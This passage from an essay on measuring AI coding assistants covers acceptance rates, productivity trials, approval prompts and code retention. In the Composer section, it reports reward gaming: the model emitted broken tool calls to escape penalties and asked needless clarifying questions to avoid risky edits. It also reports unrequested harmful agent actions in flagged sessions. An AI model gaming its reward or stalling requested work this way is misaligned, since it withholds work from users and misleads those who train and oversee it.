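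This avoids much of the problem of blind rejection, because the cursor's later position is informative whether or not the user read a suggestion. But if a programmer has overlooked a bug 200 lines away and never goes there, a prediction that points to the bug gets a low reward, even though it might have been very useful.

From 24 April 2026, GitHub could also train on interactions by users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, including the output they accepted or modified, unless they opted out. GitHub's *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* justifies the change partly by reporting that training on Microsoft employees' interactions raised acceptance rates in several languages. The policy excludes business and enterprise customers, so the individual users who supply the data may work quite differently from many of the people who use the resulting model.

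In September, GitHub replaced its separate models for completions, nearby edits and distant edits with a single model. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports that inline suggestions had accounted for 61 billion successful requests in the previous 90 days. Its second part reports that user satisfaction improved even though grey text at the cursor made up a smaller share of suggestions than before. VS Code describes grey text as the less intrusive form, so fewer intrusions can't fully explain the improvement.

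The merger also makes older rates harder to compare with newer ones. Copilot previously might send two requests at the same moment, one for a completion and one for an edit, but now it sends only one. If it showed 200 suggestions at 1,000 such moments, the shown rate per request would rise from 10% (200 of 2,000) to 20% (200 of 1,000), even though the user would see no difference.

Cursor has published no comparable figures for Tab since 2025. According to a reply on behalf of the company in the forum thread *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?*, work on the model continues, but Cursor doesn't write a post about every step. Cursor has also extended live training to its coding agent, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

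Some developers had long complained to GitHub that they wanted fewer suggestions, while others wanted more. In October 2026, GitHub let them choose between low, medium and high "eagerness", similar to Cognition's earlier "aggression" setting. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) explains that one model produces all three behaviours. To train it, GitHub collected good responses to the same prompt and sorted them by how many characters each would change.

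In their demonstration, Copilot helps build the same Python class at each setting. At low eagerness it offers five small suggestions, and at high eagerness it offers three larger ones that also anticipate later work, such as handling errors. A developer who accepted everything would have a 100% acceptance rate in both cases, but the log would contain five acceptances at low eagerness and three at high.

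## Acceptance compared with measured task results

GitHub and Cursor can count accepted suggestions within hours of releasing a model, but the count doesn't measure whether anyone finished their work sooner. To measure that, researchers have to time people working with different assistants, or with and without one, and compare the times with the acceptance rates.

### Three models in two orders

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people 35 minutes to solve as many Python tasks as they could in an online editor. Four in five participants were computer science students. The 17 tasks included interview-style problems, reshaping tables of data and extending existing code. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each solution worked. Participants had a completion tool, a chat window or no AI, and the researchers tested seven models across the two kinds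 of assistant.

Three of the models supplied completions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Meta's CodeLlama. All three are long out of date, but the comparison between acceptance and results is still useful. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness of completions (out of 10) | Time per task compared with no AI (completion and chat users) |
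|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | −64 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | +10 seconds |

Ranking the three models by acceptance rate put the best one first but the other two in the wrong order. A company choosing between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would have kept the smaller one, whose users took 22% longer per task. The differences in acceptance rate were also out of proportion to the differences in task time. Users accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often as CodeLlama-34b's but finished each task only 14 seconds sooner.

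The reversal is uncertain because the difference between 5% and 9% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed. Mozannar and colleagues also planned for 50 people per group but got about 30, so they combined each model's completion and chat users when comparing times. The acceptance rates cover only completion users, though they report the same trend for each kind of assistant. The experiment is stronger evidence that acceptance rates can miss a real difference between models than that they tend to reverse it.

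The three models rank in the same order by acceptance rate and by user rating (the first two columns), which fits the correlation GitHub found in 2022 between acceptance and how productive users felt. User ratings were a poor predictor of speed, though. Chat users rated a newer model, GPT-4o, highest of all (6.9), but it saved them no more time than GPT-3.5 did.

Participants' comments suggest why they rejected so much of CodeLlama-34b's code. In more than half of the comments about its completions, participants complained that it lacked context, compared with about three in ten for the other two models. Some suggestions were in the wrong programming language, and others imported packages that the file already imported. Programmers can dismiss such suggestions almost instantly, so a model that makes many of them may have a very low acceptance rate without wasting much of their time.

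The models' order also seemed to depend on whether participants had requested the suggestion. The editor offered suggestions after a two-second pause, but participants could also request one with a keyboard shortcut, and they were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept those they requested. Among requested suggestions, CodeLlama-34b appeared to do better than CodeLlama-7b. The overall acceptance rates may therefore reflect how each model performed when participants hadn't asked for a suggestion more than how well it helped those who had.

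Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b also stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which is consistent with the task times. But users accepted a smaller share of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions, so the accepted ones would have to stay 1.8 times as often as CodeLlama-7b's for the larger model to have a greater share of all its shown suggestions remain in the code.

Offline test scores matched time saved better than acceptance rates did here. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 scored highest and CodeLlama-7b lowest, the same order as for time saved. However, the scores were a poor guide to how much time users saved. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only about 8% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

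### METR's 2025 trial

The RealHumanEval tasks took about six minutes each, and nobody had to maintain the code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers longer and more realistic work. In this study for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

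The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The 19% figure describes early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their projects extremely well, and both tools and working habits have changed a great deal since. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more for acceptance rates, because people accept code when they believe it will help. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI, but they misjudged the difference AI made.

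(They logged their own times, so the measurements still depended on their honesty and care. But logging how long a task took doesn't require guessing how long it would have taken without AI.)

The developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. This is probably a share of lines, since Cursor recorded suggested and accepted lines. Much of the code also came from chat and agent requests, so the figure isn't comparable with the 27% for early Copilot's grey text. The trial shows that a group can accept a substantial share of an assistant's output and feel faster while being slower on average. It can't show whether higher acceptance goes with faster work, because Becker and colleagues don't compare developers who accepted more with those who accepted less.

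Some of the lost time went into code that the developers never accepted. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the code himself. An acceptance rate counts this the same as a suggestion dismissed at a glance, because it doesn't measure the time spent.

Developers also had to work on the code they accepted. All of them reported having to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the labelled screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. On the 71-minute task above, that would be about six minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and three of waiting.

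With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast, but the tasks took longer. Counting lines would therefore have wrongly suggested a large gain in productivity.

People can also overestimate an assistant that does help. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students adding to existing programs passed an average of 6.3 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, or 1.5 times as many. One student said that Copilot made them four to five times as productive as they were when searching with Google. The comparison is rough, because the number of tests passed doesn't directly measure productivity and that student may have benefited more than average.

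### What the 2026 follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect had changed direction.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
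| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, probably partly because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that stood to benefit most from AI. Task times had also become unreliable because developers worked on other things while an agent was running.

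Becker and colleagues conclude that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that their data is only very weak evidence of how much. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes the estimate for the returning developers as "essentially unchanged". That looks like a misreading of METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", which means tasks took 18% less time.

The follow-up means the old slowdown can no longer be cited as a fact about current tools, but it doesn't show that developers have become better at judging AI's effect. Their estimates of that effect have risen. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew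 that developers' earlier estimates had differed from the measured results.

### Acceptance and reported savings at Zoominfo

Most companies don't run their own trial and rely on a dashboard and a survey. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in unusual detail. Zoominfo, which sells business data, gave Copilot to more than 400 developers. Over 26 days in late 2024, the developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines.

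The acceptance rates for suggestions and for lines differ because people tended to accept shorter suggestions. Copilot showed about 6,500 suggestions a day containing about 15,000 lines, or 2.3 lines each. Based on the published rates, accepted suggestions averaged about 1.4 lines and the rest about 2.8. Zoominfo also counts partly accepted suggestions as fully accepted, which raises the suggestion rate.

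Even the 33% depends on how Zoominfo averaged it. None of the dozen main languages had a rate above about 32%, so an overall rate that weighted every suggestion equally could hardly reach 33%. The figure is probably an average of daily rates, which would give quiet weekends, when acceptance was usually higher, as much weight as busy weekdays.

In Zoominfo's survey, 90% of respondents said Copilot reduced the time their tasks took, with a median reduction of 20%, and 77% said it improved the quality of their work. The match between the median time reduction and the 20% of lines is a coincidence.

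The volume of accepted code makes the reported saving hard to explain. Developers accepted about 75,000 lines in the 26 days, or roughly ten lines per developer per working day. Typing ten lines takes much less than a fifth of a day. Perhaps the respondents used Copilot much more than their colleagues, saved time through its chat feature, or got ideas from suggestions they didn't accept. They may also have overestimated the saving, as METR's developers did.

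Zoominfo's study design can't separate these explanations. The two-week trial before the rollout had no control group, and only 72 of its 126 volunteers answered the survey. Nobody measured how long comparable tasks took without Copilot or counted defects before and after. Bakal and colleagues say they are monitoring software delivery metrics but have not yet established a causal link to Copilot. They chose the acceptance rate because GitHub recommended it, so both the choice of metric and the survey are based on how productive people feel.

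*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) notes that researchers still haven't agreed on a standard measure and use acceptance, efficiency and self-reports. The choice of measure matters a good deal if two of the three depend on the user's own judgement, as they do at Zoominfo.

### Accepted code that costs more than it saves

Accepting a suggestion wastes time when checking, editing and later repairing the code take longer than writing it would have. The user can foresee some of this work before accepting, but repairs may come weeks later.

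Suppose a suggestion takes 5 seconds to check and 10 to edit, and saves 40 seconds of writing, for a net gain of 25 seconds. If one accepted suggestion in 100 introduces a bug that takes an hour to find and fix, repairs take an average of 36 seconds per acceptance, and the gain becomes a loss of 11 seconds. The break-even point is about one such bug in 144 acceptances, counting only bugs beyond those programmers would have written themselves. A developer who accepts thousands of suggestions a year is unlikely to notice whether these extra bugs come once in 100 acceptances or once in 200, and the acceptance rate would be the same either way.

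Accepted code often creates work for people other than the developer who accepted it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in work at firms that had just adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't. Both assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

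This is good evidence that faster coding can create more work for reviewers. Chen and Stratton measured when firms adopted the tools, not how much of the output developers accepted, so it isn't direct evidence about acceptance. More revisions could also mean that updates had become larger or reviewers more cautious. A direct test would label accepted suggestions, follow them through review and release, and compare their defect rate with that of similar handwritten code.

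*Developers and Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2021 security audit that found vulnerabilities in 40% of Copilot's recommendations. That figure covers everything Copilot recommended. The share of accepted suggestions that are vulnerable depends on whether users notice the vulnerabilities. If users accept 30% of suggestions whether or not they are vulnerable, 40% of the accepted suggestions are vulnerable too. If they accept 30% of the secure suggestions and 15% of the vulnerable ones, the share falls to 25%.

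In this example, the overall acceptance rate also falls, from 30% to 24%, because the more careful users reject more bad code. A company that wanted a higher rate would prefer the careless users. Users can also filter out only the flaws they recognise, and in Oh and colleagues' security experiment, many of the professionals couldn't recognise the flaws.

Surveys don't provide the missing evidence. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* reviewed 35 surveys of people who use these tools, and only four covered quality assurance.

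### Rejected suggestions that helped

The opposite error is to count a suggestion as worthless because nobody accepted it. The programmer may have dismissed correct code by accident, which Mozannar and colleagues mention as a weakness of the measure, or she may have typed the suggested code herself.

A suggestion can help even when its code is unusable. Suppose a programmer is about to write a loop to count the words in a list, and the assistant suggests Python's Counter class, but with the wrong variable and an unnecessary sort. She rejects it and writes one correct line with Counter. The log contains a rejection, although the suggestion saved her several minutes and taught her something she can use again.

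METR's trial includes an example of help that came from information and didn't depend on accepting code. A developer asked Cursor how the project tested deprecations (warnings that a feature is due for removal), and it found a helper function that the developer hadn't known existed.

Harmful acceptances, which lose time, make an assistant look better than it is, and useful rejections, which save time, make it look worse. These two errors don't necessarily cancel out, and two models can differ in both. In this invented example, an ordinary acceptance saves 30 seconds, a harmful one loses 120, a useful rejection saves 20, and any other rejection loses 3.

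| Per 100 suggestions | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acceptances | 25 | 19 |
| Costly acceptances | 5 | 1 |
| Useful rejections | 5 | 15 |
| Other rejections | 65 | 65 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 20% |
| Time saved | 55 seconds | 555 seconds |

A has the higher acceptance rate, but B saves ten times as much time. Most of the difference comes from A's four additional accepted suggestions that needed time-consuming repairs. An experiment that times whole tasks would capture both the time saved and the time lost to repairs without anyone classifying suggestions, provided that the repairs occur within the measured period.

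### Why companies still use acceptance

The best argument for using acceptance rates is that timing whole tasks is slow and expensive. METR's first trial used 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and produced a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. If the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, narrowing the interval to plus or minus two points would take about 21,000 tasks. That would cost more than $6 million at the trial's rate of $150 an hour, and would take so long that the model would be obsolete before the developers finished.

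GitHub tests many candidate models that may differ by only a few percent. An A/B test of acceptance can detect such differences with the few hundred users per group estimated earlier, while those users carry on with their normal work. When a model changes only slightly and the display rules and suggestion length stay the same, a higher acceptance rate is a reasonable sign of improvement.

Outcome trials can compare models when the difference is large. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of developers holding tasks back, but a pilot like this couldn't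 detect a 2% improvement.

A company could run a few outcome trials a year on pairs of models it had already compared by acceptance, and check how often the model with the higher rate also produced better results. If acceptance and the trials agreed on nearly every pair, the company would have good reason to trust acceptance for the many small decisions it makes between trials. It would need a fair number of pairs, because a few could agree by chance. In the RealHumanEval experiment, acceptance ordered two of the three pairs of models correctly, but a random ranking of three models would do at least that well half the time.

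## Coding agents: approval prompts and code that is kept

Trials that time whole tasks are rare, so companies also track acceptance for coding agents. Acceptance is harder to define for agents because one task can involve several decisions, each with its own rate. These rates can differ widely, as in this invented example of a programmer who asks an agent to add a login page.

| Decision | Outcome | Rate |
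|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | 1 of 2 (she sent the first one back) | 50% |
| Approve individual actions | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Keep the changes to each file | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Merge the pull request | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Approving an action also involves a different judgment from deciding whether to keep code. A user who lets the agent run the project's tests is agreeing only that running them is safe and useful. She can't judge the finished code until it exists, so a high approval rate for actions is very weak evidence of the code's quality.

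Anthropic offers customers of its coding agent, Claude Code, a dashboard with a "suggestion accept rate", which its documentation defines as the percentage of times users accept the agent's edits to files. The dashboard also counts accepted lines of code, but doesn't subtract lines that users later delete. If the programmer in the example approved all ten file changes and undid four the next morning, the dashboard would still count all ten as accepted.

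### Automatic approval in the log

Claude Code can log an acceptance without asking the user. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, it logs each permission decision as "accept" or "reject", with a second field for the source of the decision. The source "config" means that the software decided automatically, for example because of the user's settings or a permission the user gave earlier in the session.

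Suppose an agent makes 200 edits. The software asks the user about 50 of them, and she accepts 40. The software approves the other 150 automatically. She accepted 80% of the edits she was asked about, but the log contains 190 acceptances out of 200, or 95%. If the software approved every edit automatically, the logged rate would be 100%, however many of the edits she disliked.

An analyst can usually avoid this mistake by filtering approvals by source. If a user in an interactive command-line session allows edits for the rest of the session, the log attributes only that choice to her and labels the later approvals "config". But in non-interactive sessions, and in programs built with Anthropic's agent toolkit, the later approvals carry the same label as her original choice, so one decision can look like dozens.

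The log's rejections also don't always mean that the user objected to the action. If a user closes a prompt without answering it, Claude Code treats this as a rejection with a separate source, "user_abort", but the user may only have wanted to add an instruction first. Older versions logged some technical failures as refusals by the user, much as Amazon's toolkit once logged accepted suggestions as rejected.

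Automatic approval is common, especially among experienced users. According to Anthropic research cited in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. An approval rate based on prompts therefore leaves out much of the work done by the people who use the agent most.

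### Two readings of a 97% approval rate

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by August, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Anthropic thinks two things partly explain the high approval rate. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so an agent that asks before every routine step should get a yes nearly every time. But a rate this high also suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, without reading them.

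The approval rate can't distinguish between the two. In this invented comparison, users refuse every unwanted request that they read and approve everything else.

| Per 1,000 requests | Users read everything | Users read little |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that users wouldn't want | 30 | 220 |
| Share of requests that users read | 100% | 13.6% |
| Requests refused | 30 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
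| Unwanted requests approved | 0 | 190 |

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Newer models may attempt fewer actions that users don't want, or users may have grown more used to approving requests. Neither post describes the users or the period behind its figure, so the two groups of users may also have differed.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual requests, and it does show that they still judge the agent's work. But a plan contains many choices, and a user can reject it over any one of them. If a plan has 16 separate points and a user finds each one acceptable 97% of the time, she will reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if she reads them no more carefully than she reads individual requests. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a change, since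 the agent hasn't done the work yet.

Better evidence comes from an experiment similar to the attention checks in the Clover study. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Each tester made only one such decision, so the result avoids the clustering that weakened the ITMO University trial, and the 95% interval is about 12% to 16%.

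Real users may well be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people miss many dangerous commands. But if real users refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve 59%.

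Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits "approval fatigue", Anthropic's term for people becoming less attentive as prompts accumulate. The drop could also partly reflect differences between testers, because those who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, and random timing alone wouldn't remove this problem if some testers never reached 50 prompts.

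Fatigue within a session explains few of the wrong approvals. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those tested early, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, which would have prevented only 4% of the 910 wrong approvals. Most testers approved commands without much scrutiny from the start, perhaps because of habits from earlier work or because they didn't take the practice environment seriously.

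These figures give a rough idea of how strongly an approval indicates that a request is safe. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users approve 86.4% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, and 97% of the rest. About 0.89 in 1,000 approved requests would then be dangerous, so knowing that a user approved a request would lower the chance that it was dangerous by only about 11%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This figure isn't a rate for ordinary use, because it covers only flagged sessions and relies on a model's grading. It is still a reason not to treat an approval as proof that the user wanted the result.

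Approval rates will become even harder to interpret because Anthropic began making automated checks the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. The people who still answer prompts will increasingly be those who chose to keep them, so later rates won't be comparable with the 97%.

### Keep rate and follow-up messages

Cursor judges its coding agent mainly by what users do after it has finished. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that the company uses in A/B tests. ("Harness" means the instructions, tools and other software around the model.) The first is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's code after a fixed time:

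Keep rate after *T* = agent's changes still in the code after *T* ÷ changes the agent proposed

This measure works even when the agent runs without asking permission. The denominator is everything the agent proposed, so changes that a user immediately undoes count against the agent. Heule and Katz don't specify the time intervals or how much a user can edit a change before it no longer counts as kept.

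The second measure uses a language model to estimate whether the user was satisfied with the agent's first attempt, based on her reply. Heule and Katz call it a strong sign of success if she moves on to the next feature. If she pastes in a stack trace (the error report that a crashing program prints), the agent probably failed.

A message can explain what went wrong, which a click can't. But users who never checked the code also move on to the next feature. Suppose two users receive the same faulty function. One runs it and pastes in the error, while the other makes her next request without running it. The measure counts the first case as a failure and the second as a success, although the second user now has a bug she doesn't know about. Users who give up and close the editor may send no message.

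Even a randomised A/B test can mislead if one version's mistakes are harder to notice, because users would complain about fewer of them.

Cursor has used these kinds of signals to train Composer, its own model for agent work, as well as to evaluate it. The method is similar to Tab's live training, with each cycle taking about five hours. Jackson and colleagues report the results of A/B tests for Composer 1.5:

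| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. Suppose they are relative, and that before the update 800 of every 1,000 edits persisted and 100 of every 1,000 responses drew a dissatisfied message. After the update, about 818 edits would persist and 97 responses would draw a dissatisfied message. Reliably detecting that drop in dissatisfied messages would take about 140,000 independent responses per group, by the same calculation as for the earlier A/B tests. Cursor may well have had that many, but it reports neither the starting levels nor the margins of error.

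The results are more convincing together, because a quirk that raises retention needn't also reduce complaints. Jain says in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company looks for consistent movement across several measures and doesn't optimise for any single one. The two signals aren't fully independent, though, because a user who never checks the code will keep it and won't complain. The shorter wait may also have made people happier even if the code was no better.

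Cursor sometimes rejects a change because of these measures. Heule and Katz report that Cursor tested a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, but dropped the idea because the model made so little difference to the agent's quality.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Live training twice taught Composer to avoid penalties without improving its work. The first case involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and never received the negative reward.

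A hypothetical example shows why this worked. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. Trying has an expected reward of −0.6 (0.2 − 0.8). A broken call gets the example discarded, which has no effect on training and is therefore as good as a reward of 0. With these rewards, a broken call is better than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

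Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also gets a reward of −1, a real attempt is the better choice even with a 20% chance of success.

The second case was harder to spot because a good agent should ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The reward never discouraged asking too many questions, and without intervention the model would have made fewer and fewer edits.

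A keep rate wouldn't reveal this problem, and might even rise. In an invented example, users keep 90% of edits on 60 easy requests and 50% on 40 hard ones.

| Per 100 requests | Agent edits every time | Agent asks on hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 60 |
| Edits kept | 74 | 54 |
| Keep rate | 74% | 90% |

The agent's keep rate rises by 16 points, but its users get 20 fewer useful edits. These figures leave out any edits the agent makes after the user answers its question. Cursor deliberately gave its Tab model a reward of zero for showing nothing, because the user hadn't asked for a suggestion. An agent's user has asked for work, and a needless question delays it.

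Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula. Penalising every question would have created the opposite problem, an agent that guesses when it ought to ask.

They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, since real users want their work done and apply a stricter standard than an automated score. On this view, each attempt to exploit the reward serves as a bug report. That is reasonable for faults that users notice. But a chart of edit rates revealed the needless questions, and code that looks right and fails only in rare cases might produce neither a complaint nor an unusual chart.

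The speed of training also limits what the reward can include. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor updates the model several times a day, so a bug that surfaces a month later is found much too late to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between messages. Feedback would then be less frequent, but users could judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

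### What retention misses

Code can remain in a project because nobody has looked at it again. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote made it into users' commits (saved versions of a project). In "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave the writing to the agent, the share was 65.0%. *SWE-chat* notes that the higher share could mean the agent's code suited the request better or that users scrutinised it less, in which case it is a cause for concern.

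Good code can also be removed or rewritten. If an agent builds a banner for a two-week sale and the shop removes it on time, a 30-day keep rate counts the banner as a failure. Sawada and colleagues found that later changes to agent-created files most often extended features, whereas changes to human-written files most often fixed bugs. Part of the code that never reached a commit in *SWE-chat* had been rewritten by the agent itself, perhaps on the way to a better answer.

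No single time window avoids both problems, because a programmer may not have run the code within an hour, and the project's requirements may have changed several times within six months. Published studies have tracked agents' code for periods ranging from three days to more than five months, and their findings differ on whether it lasts as long as code written by people.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such disagreements depend on measurement. The study followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and varied nine choices, including how to track a line that moves, whether a renamed variable counts as a change, and whether to compare code only within the same project.

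Code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choice of analysis changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the choice of analysis. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project being changed together. No analysis comparing code within the same project showed a difference.

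The ITMO trial had the same weakness, since its data on thousands of suggestions came from nine people. A single commit can change hundreds of lines, so a keep rate based on millions of lines may reflect far fewer decisions.

A company could learn more by recording why code changed. Rahman and colleagues labeled the purpose of code changes by hand and compared their labels with automatic ones. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people, while simple keyword rules scored 0.38. A keep rate that excluded changes made for new requirements would penalize sound code less, but it still wouldn't detect faults in code that nobody had revisited.

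### Merged pull requests

The person who merges an agent's work is often the one who requested it, so merging may be a less deliberate decision than it looks. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied public pull requests that Claude Code helped to create. About 95% were merged within seven days, and the rate didn't rise when developers switched to models with higher test scores (a change of −0.9 points, 95% interval −1.9 to +0.2). With so few left unmerged, a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The main comparisons cover only pull requests whose descriptions name the model, about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests. The study excludes work that developers abandoned before opening a pull request.

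Other collections give much lower rates, partly because they include different agents and projects. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, found that 67.6% of 71,677 pull requests from six agents were merged, ranging from 50.8% for Copilot to 82.9% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex supplied half of the data, so the overall rate depends heavily on its share. The merge rate was 80.6% for pull requests whose commits listed at least one apparently human author and committer, and 41.3% for those that listed only bots. That gap may reflect who had permission to merge as much as the quality of the code.

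The merge rate also depends on the denominator. LogicStar, which tracks agents' pull requests, divides merged pull requests by closed ones and reports a rate of 77% for Copilot. Dividing the same number of merged pull requests by all those Copilot opened gives 62%. Yu and colleagues use the second method, which counts a pull request still waiting for review as a failure.

Comparing agents with people across projects can give the opposite result from comparing them within a project, as in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 pull requests that change the configuration of servers and networks. Those with traces of an agent that the developer hadn't openly credited were merged 87.4% of the time, compared with 78.9% for human ones. Within the same project, they were merged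 4 percentage points less often than human ones. Developers seem to have used uncredited agents more in projects that merge most pull requests anyway.

Review of agents' work may be becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of projects merging all their agent pull requests without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the share for human pull requests. This is consistent with Hua's finding that most pull requests had no outside approval, because a project leaves the no-review group once it reviews a single agent pull request, even if it merges the rest without review.
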